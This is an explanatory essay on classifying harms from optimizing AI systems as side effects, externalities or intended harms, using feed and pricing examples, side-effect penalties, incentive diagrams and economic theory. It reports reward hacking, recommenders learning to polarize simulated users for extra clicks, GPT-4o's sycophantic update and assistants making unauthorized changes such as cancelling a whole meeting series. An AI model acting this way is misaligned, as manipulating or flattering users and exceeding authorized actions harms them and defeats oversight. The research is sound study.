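# Negative side effects, externalities and intended harms: three ways to classify what an optimizing AI system does wrong

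## Three ways to describe the same harm

An optimizing AI system is a program that scores its options on a quantity its developers chose and takes the option with the highest score. Social networks use such programs to order posts in a feed, and travel companies, retailers and ticket sellers use them to set prices. Both uses can harm people. A feed may make political opponents more hostile to each other, and a pricing program may charge a buyer more than a fixed price list would have.

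Computer scientists speak of negative side effects, meaning roughly damage to something that an AI system's objective leaves out. Economists speak of externalities, which are costs that fall on someone outside a transaction. Lawyers and moral philosophers ask whether the firm meant the harm, or knew of it and carried on. These descriptions are easy to confuse because one harm can fit two or all of them, though some harms fit none.

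### What it means to maximize an objective

The coded objective is the quantity that developers build a system to maximize. A computer has to be able to calculate it for every option, which shapes what firms choose. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains why this is difficult for feeds. A platform company may care about advertising revenue, about users who stay happy and come back, and perhaps about civic life. None of those goals helps a program pick which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure the long-term effect of that single choice. Platforms use engagement instead, because they can measure it for every post. The essay defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as a like, a comment or another minute of viewing.

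The program predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post it could show, then lists the posts from most to least likely. Firms measure engagement in different ways. Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube has used expected watch time. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed in January 2026. The code ranks posts from both followed accounts and the wider platform by predicted probabilities of engagement, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

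Suppose a social network gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5. A photograph of a friend's garden has a 20% predicted chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An insult aimed at a political party has an 8% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38. The network therefore ranks the insult higher, even though nobody wrote an instruction to favour insults. The formula has no term for whether the comments are friendly.

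Pricing programs follow the same pattern. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) describes software that forecasts demand from data on prices, volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness. The software estimates how each possible price would affect revenue, profit or market share, allowing for competitors' reactions, and applies the best one. Suppose the objective is revenue, and the program forecasts 100 sales at $10, 90 at $12 and 60 at $15. Revenue would be $1,000, $1,080 and $900, so the program sets the price at $12. Ten people who would have bought at $10 now go without, and the other 90 pay $2 more each. These effects enter the calculation only through revenue.

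A coded objective seldom captures everything the firm wants. Researchers call the gap between the two misspecification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes engagement as a proxy for higher-level goals, and a proxy can diverge from the goals it stands for. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Clickbait thumbnails, including sexualized images, spread across the site, and YouTube switched to ranking by watch time.

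### The people involved

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. For a feed or a pricing program, the principal is the firm that deploys it. The classic work on this relationship concerns human agents, who have their own goals, so the principal has to use rewards and penalties to get them to do what it wants. With software, the firm supplies the agent's goal, and problems can start when it supplies the wrong one.

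The system can also affect users, counterparties and outsiders. The user is the person who scrolls the feed or opens the shopping app. A counterparty is someone who transacts with the firm, such as the buyer who pays the $12 or the advertiser who pays for a place among the posts. An outsider has no part in the transaction but may still feel its effects. For example, a voter who has never opened a social media account lives with the politics that other people's feeds help to shape.

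One person can occupy several of these positions. Someone who scrolls a feed is a user, arguably a counterparty (she gives attention and data and gets a service), and a citizen of a country where millions of strangers scroll their own feeds. We therefore have to specify the harm before we can ask whether it falls on an outsider.

### The two examples about Mark

Two very short stories in Korinek and Balwit (2022), *Aligned with Whom?*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, show most clearly that the same harm can carry different labels. Korinek and Balwit object that writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want, often leave open who "we" are, so they split the problem in two. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator (their word for the principal), regardless of how this affects anyone else.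 It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

Both stories open with the same sentence, in which Mark develops a recommendation model to maximize user engagement on a social network platform. In one, Mark learns that the system sharply increases political polarization, and "he does not change course". Korinek and Balwit classify this as a failure of social alignment. The system achieved the goal Mark gave it, and by doing so imposed large externalities on society.

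In the other story, Mark is dismayed to find that the system also increases political polarization. This time the diagnosis is a failure of direct alignment. Mark did not anticipate that his model would affect its users' political views, so he specified too narrow a goal, and the polarization was a side effect.

The model, the platform, the objective and the damage are the same in both stories, and the difference is in what Mark wants. An engineer who inspected both systems could not tell them apart. The word "stark" appears only in the story where Mark carries on, but the classification doesn't depend on the size of the increase, and moving the word to the other story would not change how either case is classified.

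Direct alignment is a relation between a system and its operator's goals. If a different operator takes over, the system may no longer be directly aligned, even if it hasn't changed.

Mark asked for engagement and got it, so his dismay did not come from a malfunction. Korinek and Balwit break direct alignment into steps: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into action. Mark went wrong at the first step, because he had not worked out what else he cared about. Korinek had compared this kind of mistake to King Midas's wish in a December 2021 Brookings article, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. Midas got the gold he asked for, and lost his food and his daughter to it. Korinek and Balwit's other examples go wrong at the later steps. Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his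 brother Jonathan, and wakes his boss. Ted wants a hiring program to be free of racial bias, so he deletes the variable "race" from its data, but the program picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools.

Social alignment compares the system with society's goals, which don't depend on how Mark feels. If polarization conflicts with those goals in one story, it also does in the other. By the chapter's own definitions, then, the story in which Mark is dismayed involves two failures, though the commentary on it mentions only one.

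The stories also vary Mark's attitude and his conduct at the same time, though a person can be dismayed and still stay the course. Neither story covers a Mark who is dismayed, looks at the revenue figures and leaves the model running. They also don't cover a Mark who never checks for harm, although Korinek and Balwit observe later in the chapter that an operator may be unaware of a harm and may have too little incentive to find out.

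The Brookings article applies the same distinction to Facebook, using the Facebook Files, a series that the *Wall Street Journal* published in September 2021 with revelations from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but the platform instead became a source of rampant misinformation. Korinek counts that as a loss of direct control, because Zuckerberg plainly wanted something else. He counts most of the other problems in the Files as failures of social control, because Zuckerberg "seems to have prioritized" engagement over the common good. The hedge is appropriate, since telling the two kinds of failure apart here depends on an inference about what Zuckerberg cared about.

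### Three questions

The commentary on the Mark stories uses "side effects" when the operator minds the harm and "externalities" when he doesn't, but neither term has to depend on the operator's attitude. In the ordinary sense of the words, the polarization is a side effect in both stories, because the formula counts likes and comments and leaves out polarization however Mark feels about it. It is also an externality in both, because a nastier politics harms voters who never joined the network, whether or not Mark is sorry. The stories differ only in what Mark knows and wants, and that needs a separate description.

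It helps to take the matters one at a time:

- What does the coded objective leave out?
- Who bears the cost?
- What did the firm know and want?

Each of these three questions requires different evidence. An investigator can find out what an objective leaves out by reading it and studying how the system behaves under it, without knowing the firm's motives. Finding out who is harmed means tracing the damage to particular people and establishing whether they are users, counterparties or outsiders to the firm, which requires neither the code nor the company's emails. Finding out what the firm knew and wanted requires those emails, along with internal research, testimony, and a record of what the firm did once it learned of the harm.

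The answers can vary independently. The ninety buyers who pay $12 are parties to the sale, so their extra $180 is not a cost to an outsider. It is also income to the firm, which deployed the program to raise revenue and is unlikely to have objected to the higher price. If the buyers have a grievance, neither "externality" nor "accident" describes it. The polarized electorate has a different grievance, and expecting one word to describe both would be a mistake.

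### Engineers, regulators and courts

The choice of description matters because it determines who should be asked for a remedy. The Brookings article firmly separates direct control, a technical problem, from social control, a governance problem, and says the two "call for different solutions".

When a system departs from what its principal wants, the principal has good reason to repair it, and the repair is a job for engineers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, without any authority ordering it to. The speed of the withdrawal is better evidence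 that the behaviour was unintended than OpenAI's own statement, because an embarrassed company has some interest in denying intent.

The Mark who does not change course will not file such a bug report. His engineers could change the objective tomorrow, and Bullock and Korinek argue in *The problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, not free speech* for this kind of change, which would align recommenders' objectives with broader societal values. But the firm needs a reason to make the change, and if its own goals don't provide one, someone outside the firm must. Korinek and Balwit review the ways to do this. Mandatory impact assessments, like those for highways and pipelines, would reveal harms. Informal norms among developers and pressure from customers influence the people inside a company, but have less effect on the company itself. Laws can ban a use of AI or set minimum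 standards. Taxes, which require no finding about anyone's state of mind, suit activities that society wants to reduce but not eliminate, and the proceeds can go to the people harmed.

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Recommenders normally work this way. The findings concern how TikTok assessed and mitigated the risks, so the case can go forward without any claim that the software malfunctioned.

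The division of labour is not strict. Korinek and Balwit think that rules imposed directly on AI systems would also help a well-meaning but inexperienced entrepreneur who would otherwise do harm by accident. In the Brookings article, Korinek proposed a new federal agency that would both fund technical research on direct control and regulate for social control. A dismayed Mark who can't fix the problem may need a regulator as much as an indifferent Mark does.

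When an injured person claims in court that a firm is at fault, the main questions are what the firm knew and how it acted. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which falls well short of wanting the harm. The woman's lawyers also did not need to show an externality, a harm to outsiders, because she used the platforms herself. They built the case on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer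 and less intentional use.

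## Negative side effects: what the reward ignores and what it exploits

Much of the technical work on what a coded objective leaves out builds on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and deploys a system for it that produces "harmful and unexpected results". Whether a harm counts as an accident therefore depends partly on what the designer expected. When Mark discovers that his recommender polarizes its users, he has had an accident. If he leaves it running for another year, the polarization is no longer unexpected, though the program behaves as it did before.

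Amodei and colleagues trace accidents to several causes, and two of them begin with a wrong objective. Negative side effects arise when the designer writes an objective about one task that ignores the rest of the environment, and so "implicitly expresses indifference" to things that it may be harmful to change. Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The reward has no term for the vase, so breaking it doesn't lower the score, and an optimizer will break it if doing so raises the score even slightly. Amodei and colleagues expect such disruptions to be bad on average, since the environment may already reflect what people prefer.

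The other cause is reward hacking, where the objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might disable its own vision. It would then earn the reward without cleaning anything, whereas the robot that broke the vase still delivered the box.

### The price of a vase

The obvious repair is to subtract points for a broken vase. But a robot can also damage walls and short out electrical sockets, and no designer can list everything. Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss a general penalty on changes to the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it a form that comes to this:

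R′ = R − λ · d(state, baseline)

R is the reward for the task. The function d measures how far the current state of the world is from a baseline state, and λ sets how many points the system loses for each unit of change.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for every step. The route through the vase takes 5 steps and scores 5, while the route round it takes 7 steps and scores 3. Without a penalty, the robot goes through the vase. With a penalty of λd, where d is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't, the short route scores 5 − λ and the long route still scores 3, so the robot goes round once λ exceeds 2.

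That threshold equals the reward the robot loses by taking the detour, whatever the vase is worth. With no penalty, the robot would smash a priceless vase to save two steps, and with λ at 3 it would still smash one to save four.

Krakovna and colleagues use an omelette to explain why they prefer penalizing side effects to banning them. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from making one. With a penalty, the agent still makes the omelette if the reward for it is 10 and the penalty for the broken eggs is 3. A designer may struggle to choose the right penalty weight λ in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

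All this assumes that whoever runs the robot wants the vase intact. Suppose a point is worth $1 and the vase $50. If one firm owns both the robot and the vase, the shortcut earns it $2 but destroys the vase, for a net loss of $48. When the firm notices, it will have an engineer raise the penalty weight λ above 2. If a neighbour owns the vase, the firm gains $2 from the shortcut and the neighbour loses $50. The engineer could add the same penalty, but the firm would give up $2 and get nothing in return. The neighbour would want the penalty but can't change the program. The firm therefore needs an outside reason to add it, such as a bill for the vase. Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, but the formula doesn't determine whose losses the firm will count.

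### Compared with what?

The penalty needs a baseline, and a poor one causes new problems. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. With that baseline, the agent is penalized for every change, whoever makes it, so it can reduce its penalty by stopping people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty.

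Suppose the designer instead compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer then eats the sushi in both versions, and the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another grid world, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by simulating what follows from each so that delayed damage still counts.

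Doing nothing can be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that for a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may not be passive at all. The same difficulty arises for a feed, because an empty page is a strange baseline for comparison.

The designer also has to choose d. One earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. If a world has 100 states, all reachable at the baseline, and pushing a box into a corner makes 40 of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4. Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. It penalizes any change in how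 well the agent could achieve those goals, including improvements. In the grid worlds, each measure avoided the failures described here when Krakovna and colleagues combined it with the step-by-step comparison.

### Severity and avoidability

Outside grid worlds, side effects vary widely. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines them as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. It classifies them by seven properties, including reversibility, frequency and whether the agent can observe them. Of the seven, severity and avoidability bear most directly on what an operator should do.

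Negative side effects range from nuisances to failures so dangerous that the operator has to suspend the system. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many cases lie in between, like a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. An operator is unlikely to withdraw a fleet over that, so the cars keep splashing people while someone works on a fix.

Whether a side effect is avoidable depends on the alternatives. If every road to the destination has puddles, somebody has to weigh the trip against the wet pedestrians. In the vase example, suppose every route has a vase on it, so that the robot scores 5 − λ for delivering the box and 0 for staying where it is. If λ is above 5, the robot stays. If λ is between 2 and 5, it delivers the box and breaks a vase, though it would take a vase-free detour if there were one. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe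 a method that fixes a slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. A slack of 2 would be just enough to allow the detour.

They add that a side effect does not prove the objective was wrong. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move out of the street. Avoiding obstacles was a sensible objective, and the cars lacked only the knowledge that they could scare the birds away by edging forward. Users may also accept a system once they learn that its side effects are unavoidable. However, the side effects of a self-driving car can also affect pedestrians, who did not choose to use it.

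### Office assistants that do too much

Language models that act through software tools have more mundane side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and three other institutions, tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified what counted as success and, separately, which changes the user had authorized. They counted every other change as collateral damage. For example, a user asks the assistant to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and it cancels that meeting and then the whole series. A test that checks only whether the meeting is gone would count this as a success.

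The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, but this figure includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks, which had no goal that a run could fail. One of these tasks asked the assistant to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when the thread held two such messages. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is the better estimate of how often an assistant does the job but also changes something it shouldn't. The share of all runs with an unauthorized change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

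The benchmark needs no baseline state or distance measure, since the researchers ask only whether the user allowed a change. The drawback is that they measure permission rather than harm. An unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation, just as a message to the wrong customer does, although they separately record whether a change was visible outside the office.

Telling three of the models to confirm before acting reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. This is the same kind of tradeoff as the robot's two extra steps. However, a missing term in an objective cannot explain every failure. All the models had an instruction to ask when a request was unclear, yet on the ambiguous tasks they went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains agents on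 examples of actions they must not take, but none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant.

Both evaluations concern actions that change something. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) adds that merely reading can have a side effect if it removes an option the agent needs later and cannot restore. An everyday example would be opening a link that works only once.

### Effects on the path to reward

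The harm in all these examples is incidental to the task, and the system would score just as well without it. A feed that changes its users' opinions may be different, because the change itself can bring in clicks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to tell these cases apart using causal influence diagrams.

Such a diagram is a set of points joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Some points are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the system maximizes), and the rest are other facts about the world. In the recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from posts to the user's opinions, and a third runs from those opinions to clicks.

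Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over something, call it X, if it can affect its utility by way of X. To test for one, take the best available policy and leave its posts as they are, but set the user's opinions to what they would have been after different posts. If expected clicks change, the incentive exists. In symbols, there is an incentive if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

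E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Suppose a recommender can show a user posts about politics or cookery. After a month of politics, her views have hardened and she clicks on 40 of every 100 political posts. With the views she would have had after a month of cookery, she would click on 30 of the same posts. Cookery posts would get only 25 clicks per 100, so politics is the better choice for the recommender even without the change in her views. That change adds ten clicks per 100 political posts, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over her views.

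The same test applies to the vase. If the robot took the same route but the vase mended itself right after the robot passed, the robot would still arrive in 5 steps and score 5. The robot took that route because it was short, and breaking the vase added nothing to its score.

A designer can often apply the test by looking at the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. They write that their incentives "do not consider side-effects", since every optimal policy might change some X that has no effect on utility. For example, users might lose sleep to late-night scrolling under every profitable policy. If tired people click as much as rested ones, the lost sleep is a side effect in the strict sense.

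An objective can indirectly give weight to something it has no term for. A formula that counts clicks has no term for political opinions, but if hardening people's opinions brings in ten more clicks, the hardening adds ten clicks to the score. The hardening is then an exploited effect, which means the system causes it because doing so raises the coded objective.

Ignored effects are easier to prevent than exploited ones. If someone clears a second five-step route across the room, the robot can avoid the vase without taking extra steps, and even the smallest penalty for breaking it will make the robot do so. When an effect is exploited, blocking one way of producing it still leaves the system rewarded for finding another. If the firm bans one sort of post that hardens opinions, training will tend to favour whichever remaining posts harden them.

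Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. A diagram shows that an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and whoever draws it has to know which variables affect which. For example, researchers would have to measure whether hardened opinions really produce more clicks on a given platform.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system's incentives for influence include accidental side effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) includes them, and observes that excluding them rests on an assumption that accidental effects are generally more innocuous than ones a system has an incentive to produce. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain when this assumption holds. They call a part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily do harm there, and stable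 if undirected action is unlikely to. A puzzle box is both, because it comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be similar, and they say that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable. Classifying a harm as a side effect therefore describes how it comes about but does not establish how severe it is.

### Two experiments on simulated users

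Two groups of researchers have tested whether ordinary learning programs will increase their reward by changing people's opinions. Both used simulated people and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) had a program recommend 30 political articles, one after another, to each simulated user. The articles came from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and each user consisted of three probabilities, one for clicking on each source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the others. The other users were a moderate left user, a centrist, and two users on the right who mirrored those on the left. Each time the program showed partisan users an article from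 the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization. The program's only inputs were its own past recommendations and the user's clicks.

The trained program then ran 10,000 times with each user. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of each run learning their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist's opinions did not change in response to recommendations, and the program served the centrist's existing tastes. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part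 of the training.

A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, the difference between a 40% and a 10% chance of a click, so eight such articles lose 2.4. To make up for that over the last 15 recommendations, the program has to raise the user's chance of clicking from 40% to 56%, which is well below the 75% ceiling.

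The second phase is hard to explain unless the program was polarizing users for later gain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal test of intention, taken from earlier work, that fits this case well. Under this test, a system intends to influence something if, were the effect guaranteed to happen anyway, another policy would do at least as well. If left-wing users' views were going to harden regardless, the program would do better to show them left-wing articles from the start, so by this test it showed them right-wing articles in order to change them.

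Polarizing people gained the program little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the program with a crude policy that recommends sources at random for the first third of a run and then sticks to whichever has done best, and the two earned similar rewards. Yet the program settled on polarizing people again each time they retrained it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a myopic recommender, which maximized engagement at the current step, with a reinforcement learner, which maximized it over the long run. They also trained versions of both with a penalty for shifting users' tastes. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started their simulated users close together. At each step a user saw a selection of items, chose one, and then shifted towards tastes that the expected content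 would satisfy more easily. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

They scored the chosen items in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by the users' initial tastes, and by the tastes the users would have developed with a feed of random items. Each figure is a run's total, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting tastes | By random-feed tastes |
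|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learner got the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle, where they happily chose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The myopic program pushed users towards the same region, though less strongly. Its push was a side effect, because users' later tastes could not raise the immediate score it was maximizing. The reinforcement learner's push was an exploited effect, because it earned reward from those later tastes. Measurements of the users alone would show the same harm in both cases, differing only in degree.

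This penalty resembles the one for the vase, with the users' original tastes as the starting-state baseline and the random feed as a stand-in for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that optimized blindly for the original tastes would actively try to keep people from changing, much as the agent in the restaurant keeps the sushi from the customer. They describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, and it leaves the penalized learner below even the unpenalized myopic program. A firm that sells advertising by the minute would probably consider that loss significant, and it is in the same position as the firm with the neighbour's vase.

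In both experiments the researchers built a world where manipulation increases reward, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their setup for this reason. The results show that standard methods will find manipulation when it increases reward, but not that it does so on a real platform. Companies do use these methods. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its systems, and Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. In 2022, however, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

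Showing that a feed changes opinions is not enough to establish user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a program exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. On a live platform, an investigator would therefore need evidence that users whose preferences have changed bring in more engagement and that the system's choices depend on this. If an experiment finds more hostility among users of a ranked feed, the hostility could be a side effect that the system exploits or one that it only causes.

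Exploitation can occur even with a myopic ranking formula. Suppose a firm tries ten versions of its feed for three months and keeps the one with the most viewing time. If that version gained viewing time by hardening users' opinions, the firm has selected for hardening, even though each version optimized only for the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on a laboratory counterpart, population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and favours the best performers.

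### Closing the path

An engineer can try to stop a recommender from exploiting users' opinions by cutting the path from those opinions to the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Hardening the user's opinions would then earn the system nothing. Farquhar and colleagues generalize this by training an agent to count only the effects of its actions that do not pass through what they call delicate parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for.

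Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for reasons of their own. A user who becomes interested in politics would keep getting a feed based on an outdated model of her tastes. To fix that, the firm has to separate the changes its feed caused from those that would have happened anyway, which is the baseline problem again. Farquhar and colleagues also note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects their method needs.

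Even a completely successful redesign would leave some harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to control opinions may still change them systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. The redesigned agent would ignore its effect on users' opinions instead of exploiting it, and users might be better off or might hardly notice.

Researchers in this field use "side effect" loosely enough to obscure the difference between what a reward ignores and what it exploits. Carroll and colleagues write that systems which optimize for the long term will have incentives to manipulate users "as a side-effect". That is right if a side effect is anything the designers didn't plan, but in the strict sense, manipulation learned because it earns reward is not a side effect and is closer to reward hacking. It isn't quite reward tampering either, since the system counts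 every click correctly and, as Kasirzadeh and Evans stress, changes the user instead.

Whether an effect is exploited depends only on how the program earns its score, while whether the firm itself uses a harm as a means depends on the firm's plans. If polarized users comment more, and Mark's program learned to polarize them for that reason, then the polarization was an exploited effect from the start, even in the story where he is dismayed.

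## Externalities: costs borne outside the transaction

Economists classify harms by who bears them, whether the program ignores the harm or exploits it. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction who did not agree to it and neither receives nor pays compensation for it. Externalities can be beneficial, as in Korinek and Balwit's example of an AI tool for scientific discovery, which may do far more good for society than for its developer.

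The classic account is Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He distinguished two returns on each extra unit of resources that a business invests. The private net product is what the investor gets, and the social net product is what everyone gets, including the investor. Business people are generally interested only in the private net product, so when the two differ, they invest too much in some activities and too little in others. One reason the two differ is that A, while providing a paid service to B, incidentally harms or helps other people, and nobody can make A compensate those harmed or make those helped pay A.

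### Traffic on a side street

Suppose a navigation app takes a driver off a jammed main road and through a residential street. She saves time, and the app company keeps a satisfied user. The people who live on the street have no part in the arrangement, but they get the noise and the danger. Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2018) observe in *POTs* that heavy use of apps such as Waze can also worsen congestion for everyone on the road.

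Say the app can divert up to 400 cars an hour. The first hundred save the most time, and each further hundred saves less as the side street fills up. Every hundred costs the residents $50.

| Cars diverted | Drivers gain | Residents lose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | $100 | $50 | +$50 |
| Second 100 | $70 | $50 | +$20 |
| Third 100 | $40 | $50 | −$10 |
| Fourth 100 | $10 | $50 | −$40 |

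An app that minimizes its users' travel time diverts all 400 cars, because even the last hundred save some time. In Pigou's terms, the private net product of the last hundred is $10 and the social net product is minus $40. With all 400 cars diverted, the drivers gain $220 and the residents lose $200, for a net gain of $20. With 200 cars, the drivers gain $170 and the residents lose $100, for a net gain of $70. With no cars diverted, the net gain is zero, which is worse than leaving the app unrestricted.

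The efficient amount of harm is therefore $100 an hour. The efficient amount is rarely zero, because the activity that causes a harm usually also does some good, and the first units of activity tend to do the most good. Korinek and Balwit apply the same reasoning to AI, saying that a system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having, provided society has taken the losses into account.

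Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that such harms are reciprocal, because preventing A from harming B harms A. He objected to economists asking how to restrain A, and said the aim should be to "avoid the more serious harm". In one of his cases, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed a doctor. Stopping the machinery would have meant more medical care and fewer sweets, and the economic question was whether the extra care was worth more than the lost sweets. Likewise, keeping cars off the side street would delay the drivers.

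Coase also considered what would happen if the two sides could bargain at no cost. If drivers have the right to use the street, the residents will pay them to give up the fourth hundred trips, since any price between $10 and $50 suits both sides. They will also buy out the third hundred for between $40 and $50, but they won't pay the $70 it would take to stop the second. If the residents have the right to a quiet street, the drivers will buy permission for only the first 200 cars. The street ends up with 200 cars either way, but the money goes to different people, so efficiency alone doesn't determine who should have the right.

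In practice, several hundred strangers in passing cars can't negotiate with the residents, so the initial rule usually stays in place. An app company could bargain for all its users at once because it controls their routes, but it has little reason to as long as the law lets it use the street for free.

### Which externalities are worth correcting

Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that economists relied heavily on the concept without defining it rigorously. In their definition, A's wellbeing, or utility, depends on things that A controls and on at least one thing, Y, that B controls:

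u_A = u_A(X₁, …, X_m, Y)

An externality exists at the margin if a small change in Y would change A's utility, so that ∂u_A/∂Y ≠ 0. This condition is so broad that it covers someone who dislikes the colour of the house across the road.

An externality is Pareto-relevant if Y can be changed in a way that makes A better off without making B worse off. For a harm, this means that A would pay more for a small reduction in Y than B would lose from it. At 400 cars, the residents would pay $50 to remove a hundred, and the drivers would lose only $10, so the externality is Pareto-relevant. At 200 cars, the residents still lose $100 an hour and would still like a quieter street. But they would pay only $50 to remove another hundred, and the drivers would lose $70, so there is no case on efficiency grounds for reducing the externality further.

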